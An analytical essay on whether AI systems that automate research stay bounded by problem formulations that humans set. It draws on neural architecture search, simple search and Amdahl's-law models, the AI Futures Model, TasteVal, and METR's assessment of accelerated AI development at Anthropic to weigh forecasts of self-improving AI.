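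The evidence from mathematics therefore counts against the claim that human questions also fix the methods and answers, but it barely weakens the claim that the questions come from humans. Humans posed the questions about the exponent, the zeta function and the equations, as well as the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) recounts how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with Claude in November 2026. A prompt that states such a problem may take one line, but the line relies on definitions that people refined over decades, so calling it "a single prompt" understates the human contribution.

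The model did formulate some intermediate problems itself, such as the one about networks that test for different words, which nobody had asked it about. Long proofs need intermediate statements, and someone has to decide which ones are worth proving. It soon becomes clear whether a choice was good, because the statement either helps complete the proof or doesn't. A model therefore gets some practice in posing problems with a clear score, contrary to the third premise. But there is no such score without a larger goal to show whether the intermediate problem was worth posing.

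Success in mathematics may also be weak evidence about other fields. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, points out that OpenAI did not explain its procedure, and that the model could owe its success to methods that work only where answers can be verified. The results don't rule this out. On the other hand, Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, criticizes people who respond to every advance by naming something AI has not yet done. Choosing good questions could easily become the next thing they name, so the argument for a lasting limit needs more support than the fact that agents haven't done it so far.

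### Three senses of "bounded"

People who call automated researchers "bounded" by human framings may mean that the systems cannot leave those framings, that they tend to stay in them, or that people keep them there. Each claim needs its own evidence and could stop being true for a different reason.

The claim that AI systems are unable to reformulate problems is the strongest and has the least support. AM may have been unable to, since it had no way of producing the heuristics it needed. For current models, a convincing case would require repeated failures by agents that had ample time, clear instructions to reframe the problem and some reward for doing so. Six days of work, or 45 minutes on one GPU, can't show this. The proofs of 2026 don't show that models can reformulate problems either, because nobody asked the model to find a better question than the one in the prompt.

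There is much more evidence that agents tend to stay within the problem formulation humans give them than that they are unable to leave it. Different instructions or further training can change this tendency considerably. It can hold back a whole field if everyone uses similar models with default settings, but it is a weak basis for predicting a permanent limit.

When people keep the agents within a given problem formulation, the limit is a decision about how to use them. OpenAI's research staff set the priorities for its agents, and would do so even if the agents could set better ones. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, defends such a limit on principle. He argues that AI can help explore and evaluate questions, but that "a machine cannot decide what matters to *us*". His claim is about who has the authority to set the goals, so a machine that posed more fruitful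 questions than any mathematician would not refute it.

Tao (2026), in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, quotes the statement in a summary of a British academy's report that human expertise in identifying promising questions "will remain essential". It is unclear from the summary whether AI will be bad at this or whether people ought to keep doing it. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, are more explicit. They expect mathematicians to keep formulating and ranking questions even if AI becomes much better at research, but they allow that AI may eventually surpass people at this too. They therefore base their case for mathematicians on expanding human knowledge rather than on a lasting limit of AI.

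A limit set by people also depends on which people set it. In 2026, Tao published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration in which 25 Fields Medal winners objected that AI companies were using open problems as benchmarks and that the companies' goals conflicted with those of mathematics. After the October release, the Association for Human Mathematics complained that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) considers that complaint misguided and compares it to G. H. Hardy asking who had requested Ramanujan's identities. Mathematicians had asked the questions, often long ago, but they had not chosen which ones to attempt in 2026, how fast, or with what model.

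A rule that people choose the research problems may not be enough to keep that choice with them. If Cohn is right that knowing what to ask depends on understanding, people who stop following the proofs will gradually lose the ability to choose the next problem well. They could still formally make the decision by approving a list of questions, but a model would have formulated those questions.

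## What the evidence implies for forecasts of automated AI research

People supplied the search space and training recipe for neural architecture search (NAS), which news reports in 2017 presented as AI that designs AI. In the narrow search spaces of the time, these human choices also accounted for most of the accuracy. AI companies now report that agents do a growing part of their research, and forecasts of very fast AI progress rely on such reports. Someone who remembers NAS may want to discount these reports on the grounds that people are again doing more of the work than it seems.

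Whether forecasters should discount automated research for the human contribution depends on whether they are measuring progress so far or extending the trend. Suppose a laboratory's progress has doubled because agents now run the experiments, while people still choose the questions. The people deserve a large share of the credit, but progress has still doubled, and subtracting their share from the doubling would be a mistake. Their share matters when a forecaster extends the trend, because the part of the work that people do may not speed up with the rest.

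### How far the comparison with NAS holds

Gideoni and colleagues argue that the search space matters far more than the search algorithm in code evolution, which is one reason to discount forecasts of automated AI research. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) offer another in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, citing Karpathy, Tao and others for the view that agents do advance the state of the art, but only by picking low-hanging fruit. By contrast, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the *AI Futures Model* (2025), describes the last ten years as "one vaunted limitation after another being overcome".

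For forecasters, the main lesson of NAS is that gains in search efficiency can be a poor guide to gains in the networks found. Between late 2016 and early 2018, weight sharing cut the GPU time for a search more than a thousandfold. The error on CIFAR-10 fell only from 3.65% for Zoph and Le's network to 2.76% for DARTS, partly because there was little error left to remove. A forecast of AI designing AI that extended the trend in GPU time would have predicted much better networks than these.

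NAS also lacked a feedback loop. A better image network did not make Zoph and Le's controller any better at searching, whereas a better way to train language models produces better agents for the next round. The random baselines that made NAS look weak came from narrow spaces, where a search algorithm can improve little on random sampling, but an agent that can edit any code has a far wider space to search.

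### More search in a fixed space

A laboratory with cheap agents can run many more experiments on each problem that people formulate. To estimate what this buys, treat each experiment as an independent draw from a fixed space, with scores that follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected best of $n$ draws is $\mu + m_n\sigma$, where

$$m_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, n \, \varphi(x)\, \Phi(x)^{n-1} \, dx$$

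Here $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi(x)^{n-1}$ is the probability that all the other draws fall below $x$. The last column uses a standard deviation of 0.23 points, the spread among random networks in the DARTS space.

| Draws | $m_n$ | Expected best, in points above the average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.58 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 0.89 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 1.12 |

Going from 100 to 10,000 draws from the DARTS space adds about 0.31 points, and the next hundredfold increase adds less. About a quarter of the variation in that space comes from the random seed, so only about 0.23 points of the gain would remain after retraining. By comparison, Yang and colleagues gained more than 3 points by changing the training recipe.

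The same arithmetic gives a much larger gain in a wider space. If the spread were 5 points, a hundredfold increase would add 6.7 points. Where successes are rare, the normal distribution is the wrong model. In the simplest AutoML-Zero task, one random program in ten million beat the standard learner, so 100,000 draws would have about a 1% chance of finding such a program, and ten million draws about a 63% chance. Both calculations also assume independent draws, whereas agents can build on their earlier results.

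A forecaster can't estimate how much progress extra agents will produce without some idea of how much improvement is possible within the problems as people have formulated them. If thousands of copies of an agent tune the same narrow script, most of them add almost nothing.

### A human step in a fast process

A second model looks at time instead of scores. Suppose formulation takes a share $h$ of the original work and stays at its old pace, while everything else runs $s$ times faster. The whole process then speeds up by

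$$\frac{1}{h + \dfrac{1-h}{s}}$$

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. The two values of $h$ below are illustrations, not measurements.

| Formulation's share of the original work | Speedup if the rest runs 20 times faster | Speedup if the rest takes no time | Formulation's share of the time after a 20-fold speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.9 | 10 | 69% |
| 30% | 3.0 | 3.3 | 90% |

With a 30% share, even infinitely fast agents would raise the speedup only from 3.0 to 3.3. The last column also suggests that researchers in such a laboratory would spend most of their time deciding what to do. They might conclude that AI had hardly changed the important part of their job, even though the laboratory was working three to seven times as fast as before.

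One objection is that a single formulation can serve many runs. If each formulation serves ten runs, the human time per run falls to a tenth, and the speedup in the 30% case rises from 3.0 to about 15. But if the ten runs search the same space, they run into the diminishing returns of the first model. Reuse helps much more when one set of instructions covers many different problems. OpenAI could set its model thousands of mathematical problems because people had written them down long before. A laboratory that wants to do the same needs a similar stock of well-stated problems, which much of AI research lacks.

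The human share can also change. AI can help with formulation, as Opus 5.0 did when it built its own tests after people withheld the score. If AI made formulation three times as fast, the speedup in the 30% case would be 7.4. The share could instead grow, because agents may use up the problems that are easy to state and score, leaving people with the ones that take longest to formulate.

### How forecasting models treat research taste

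Forecasters usually discuss this human step under the name of research taste. The *AI Futures Model*, by Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and two colleagues, defines taste much as TasteVal does. The model has three stages:

1. AI automates coding, until it can replace a project's whole coding staff.
2. AI's research taste catches up with that of the best human researcher, at which point the project no longer needs human researchers.
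3. AI improves itself, possibly as far as superintelligence. The forecasters set this bar very high: on nearly every kind of mental work, such an AI must be ahead of the top humans by twice as much as they are ahead of a typical professional.

Coding matters less as the process goes on, because limited compute for experiments holds the project back. The fastest runs of the model therefore depend on a "taste-only singularity", in which each doubling of AI capability takes less time than the last purely because taste keeps improving. Whether this happens depends on whether better taste increases the value of each experiment enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

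A simplified version shows how sharp the dividing line is. Keep experiment compute fixed, and suppose that each doubling of capability makes an experiment $2^{\tau}$ times as valuable through better taste, while the next doubling needs $2^{\beta}$ times as much research effort. Each doubling then takes

$$2^{\beta - \tau}$$

times as long as the one before. If $\tau$ exceeds $\beta$ by 0.2, each takes about 13% less time, and the durations add up to a finite total. With a first doubling of one year, infinitely many would fit into about 7.7 years, which is why forecasters speak of a singularity, though physical limits would stop the process earlier. If $\beta$ exceeds $\tau$ by 0.2, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last and progress keeps slowing down. A modest error about taste can therefore turn one kind of future into the other.

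The forecasters say they had little data and call many of the parameter values intuitive guesses. Kokotajlo trusts the model less on the speed of takeoff than on the date when AI automates coding. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticizes the model's sensitivity to another guess, how fast the length of tasks AI can handle accelerates. Changing that parameter alone could move the date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. METR's own model has fewer parts, but it treats taste and engineering as one skill, so it can't show what would happen if taste lagged behind.

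Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth asked in 2025 whether AI could improve AI software fast enough to sustain rapid progress on fixed hardware. Cunningham and Shetty group this work with models that begin when AI can do research at a human level. In those models, progress reduces the compute needed to run each AI researcher, so more of them can run at once. A lasting human advantage in formulating problems would delay the starting point, but the models do not represent that advantage separately afterwards.

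### New ideas and incremental gains

Cunningham and Shetty's own model gives agents a limited reach. It compares possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, and agents only a share $\lambda$ near the bottom. Let $x_H$ and $x_A$ be spending on people and agents, and $r_H$ and $r_A$ the rates at which they find apples. The share still on the tree is

$$\lambda e^{-r_H x_H - r_A x_A} + (1-\lambda)e^{-r_H x_H}$$

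Unlimited spending on agents removes the first term but doesn't change the second. Suppose agents can reach half the apples (the low ones) and find them ten times as fast as people do for the same money. Under Cunningham and Shetty's formula for the best budget, all spending goes to agents until they have picked 89% of the low apples, and then all of it goes to people. The agents produce a one-time jump, after which the same spending on people removes the same percentage of the remaining apples as it did before.

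This discount is more useful than one drawn from NAS because it predicts something measurable. An agent's first run on a problem should help a lot, and its second should help much less. Cunningham and Shetty's estimates of what agents could add as of March 2026 range from a week to a month of professional work, and running an agent twice does not add twice as much.

The model has an important, acknowledged omission: a human discovery creates new small improvements for agents to find. Each new AI model can also find harder improvements. Agents could then sustain the process without people if every doubling of their ability produced more than one doubling in the next generation. That depends on how many fairly simple improvements remain and how often progress needs a deep one.

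The main case study is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible. Since May 2024, 77 records have cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. Muon, an optimizer that people developed for the contest, cut the time by 21% in one step. Two contributions from AI systems, a faster library call and a merged pair of GPU operations, saved about 1.2% and 0.9%. The Decoder reports that later tests by METR found real gains of about 1% from GPT-5.5 and 1.5% from Opus 4.8, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise.

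The contrast between deep human improvements and shallow automated ones is less clear than it looks from these numbers, because many of the human records imported known techniques. One of the largest, a 32% speedup, combined a normalization method with squared ReLU, which Primer's automated search had found years earlier.

### TasteVal's result in two forecasts

Jaffe and Sherburn replaced some of the guesses about taste with results from TasteVal, their benchmark of how well models design and interpret experiments. They plotted each model's compute multiplier against its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, because forecasting models express taste relative to general capability. Since the release of GPT-5.2, the multiplier has doubled every 4.6 points on the index, compared with every 15.7 points before. Kokotajlo had assumed about 8 points in his parameters from August 2026.

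| Result of the AI Futures Model | Kokotajlo's parameters | With TasteVal's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median date of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. It assumes that the recent rate continues, and that taste improves as fast in the largest AI projects as on tasks with one GPU and a quick, clean score. It also assumes that the parts of taste they did not measure, especially the choice of problems, improve at the same rate. If those parts improve more slowly, the results are upper bounds. The interval around 4.6 runs from 3.1 to 8.8, so the data don't exclude Kokotajlo's original value.

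The assumption about unmeasured parts matters a great deal. Suppose taste is the geometric mean of two equally important skills, running experiments and choosing problems, and skill at running experiments doubles every 4.6 points.

| Skill at choosing problems | Points on the index per doubling of overall taste |
|---|---|
| Doubles every 4.6 points | 4.6 |
| Doubles every 15.7 points | 7.1 |
| Does not improve | 9.2 |

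In the last case, overall taste improves more slowly than Kokotajlo had assumed, so the measurement is no reason to move the date earlier. Equal weights are a guess, but no experiment has produced better ones.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tried a second model, *The economics of recursive self-improvement*, which Cunningham and another group of colleagues published in 2026. There, AI can speed up algorithmic progress on its own only if each point on the index increases research effort by more than 0.154 in logarithmic terms, or about 17%. Cunningham's group put the actual effect at about 0.09 and left taste for later work. TasteVal's rate adds a second channel, because better taste makes experiment compute go further:

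$$\frac{\ln 2}{4.6} \approx 0.151 \text{ per point}$$

This matters only in proportion to the share of research spending that goes to experiments AI directs. Jaffe and Sherburn find that progress in a fully automated laboratory sustains itself if the return to researcher quality, $\gamma$, exceeds about 0.21. The group's estimate of $\gamma$ is 0.15 to 0.3, and most of that range is above the threshold.

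However, if a third of the spending still goes to human researchers, only the upper half of the range supports self-sustaining progress, and none of it does if experiments also take more than about 30% of the budget. The forecast therefore depends heavily on whether people still have to do part of the research, which TasteVal does not measure.

### The acceleration at Anthropic

Laboratories offer more direct evidence than benchmarks. From August to October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing employees and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates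 Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the figures:

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, with 95% interval | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1–2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If the causes simply add together, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of twice as fast. But METR found that AI on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

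The effect was larger than at least one informed observer had expected. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anyone who had applied a heavy NAS-style discount would also have underestimated the effect.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on researchers. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. The argument has four steps:

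1. Capability grows through both better algorithms and more training compute. If the two used to contribute equally and compute keeps its pace, doubling the total requires algorithms to improve three times as fast. If algorithms contributed two thirds, the factor is 2.5. Cotra allows for 2 to 3.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and experiments. If each matters equally, progress grows with the square root of labor, so researchers need to get four to nine times as much done.
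3. Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times.
4. Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold uplift, which roughly agrees.

The result depends heavily on the second step. If labor mattered twice as much as experiments, a 2.5-fold acceleration would require a fourfold uplift instead of sixfold. Staff reports are also poor confirmation, because people can feel much faster at their own tasks while the project waits for something else.

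By Amdahl's law, a tenfold uplift means that any part of researchers' work that still runs at its old speed took up at most 10% of their time before the uplift. If the rest runs 20 times faster, that part took up only about 5%. So if Cotra's estimate is roughly right, either formulation was a small part of the work or AI has already sped it up too.

Outsiders can't check whether the need for humans to formulate problems limits progress, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including details of bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The public measure also consists of benchmark scores on tasks with clear answers, where a human bottleneck in formulating problems would be hardest to see.

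### What Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out a way to track the share of AI research that AI performs. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records, sorted them into categories and had Claude rate the degree of automation. In August, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of the work from a high-level instruction while people supervised. Claude led or collaborated on over 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

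The 26% can't explain the acceleration by itself. If the work that Claude led had taken no time at all and the rest had stayed the same, the total would have sped up by only

$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.26} \approx 1.35$$

An uplift as large as Cotra's would have to come mostly from help with work that people still lead. The rise from 1% to 26% in six months is fast, and Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027. It is reasonable to discount this extrapolation for two reasons. AI probably takes over the most easily specified tasks first, so the last quarter of the work may take much longer to automate than the first. The ratings also come from the same family of models that did the work.

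### The public record outside the laboratories

*How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for acceleration in seven long-running public records, including NanoGPT, the chess program Stockfish, CIFAR-10 and the exponent of matrix multiplication. As of August 2026, none showed a change comparable to the recent jump in mathematical discoveries or in software vulnerabilities found. These problems have a clear score, and agents had already contributed to two of them, so the result is a reason for more caution about claims of progress in optimization.

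OpenAI's model has since changed one of the seven records. In October 2026, it lowered the exponent of matrix multiplication by about 0.12, more than a quarter of the total reduction that people had made between Strassen's method and 2024. A small local improvement could not have achieved this. However, the result was in mathematics, where a model can check each step without running an experiment. A new training method for large language models can't be checked this way, so someone has to pay for a training run to test it.

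### Patel and Erdil

Forecasters who have seen this evidence still disagree by a decade or more. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of how fast AI advanced in mathematics.

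In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. With TasteVal's rate, the AI Futures Model gives a 50% chance of superintelligence by about 2029, compared with Erdil's 20%, though the two definitions differ.

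The evidence on search spaces bears more on Patel's reason than on either date. In mathematics, the model had thousands of problems that were already formulated and a reliable way to check answers. AI research has some problems like that, and METR's result suggests that progress on them is already fast. Expecting every field to progress at the pace of mathematics assumes that models will either also learn to formulate problems or seldom need to.

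### Observations that would change the discount

Several observations would justify a smaller discount:

- One agent keeps improving a problem that the same agent has already worked on, at close to its first rate. The apple-picking model predicts a plateau.
- Agents contribute changes as large and as widely used as Muon to public records.
- Newer models lose less when people withhold the score. In TasteVal, the newer of two models lost about as large a share of its multiplier as the older one.
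- Studies that begin with an agent's question turn out as useful as studies that begin with a person's, when neither the teams nor the judges know the source.

Others would justify a larger one:

- Scores on well-specified tasks keep accelerating, while performance on open-ended work does not.
- Progress jumps when a laboratory adopts a new model and then returns to its old rate until the next. Frequent releases can hide this pattern, so testing for it means following one model for months.
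- Human hours per finished project stop falling, even as agents get faster and cheaper.
- The acceleration at Anthropic shrinks toward 1.4 or less as outsiders test more of its models on the same tasks as everyone else's.

A strong result from independent samples would not belong in either list. If a laboratory's elaborate agent system does no better than asking the same model many times, the system deserves less credit, but the model may deserve more, and a forecast depends on what the two can do together. The hours people spend on formulation would be more informative, and a laboratory could publish them without revealing any of its methods.
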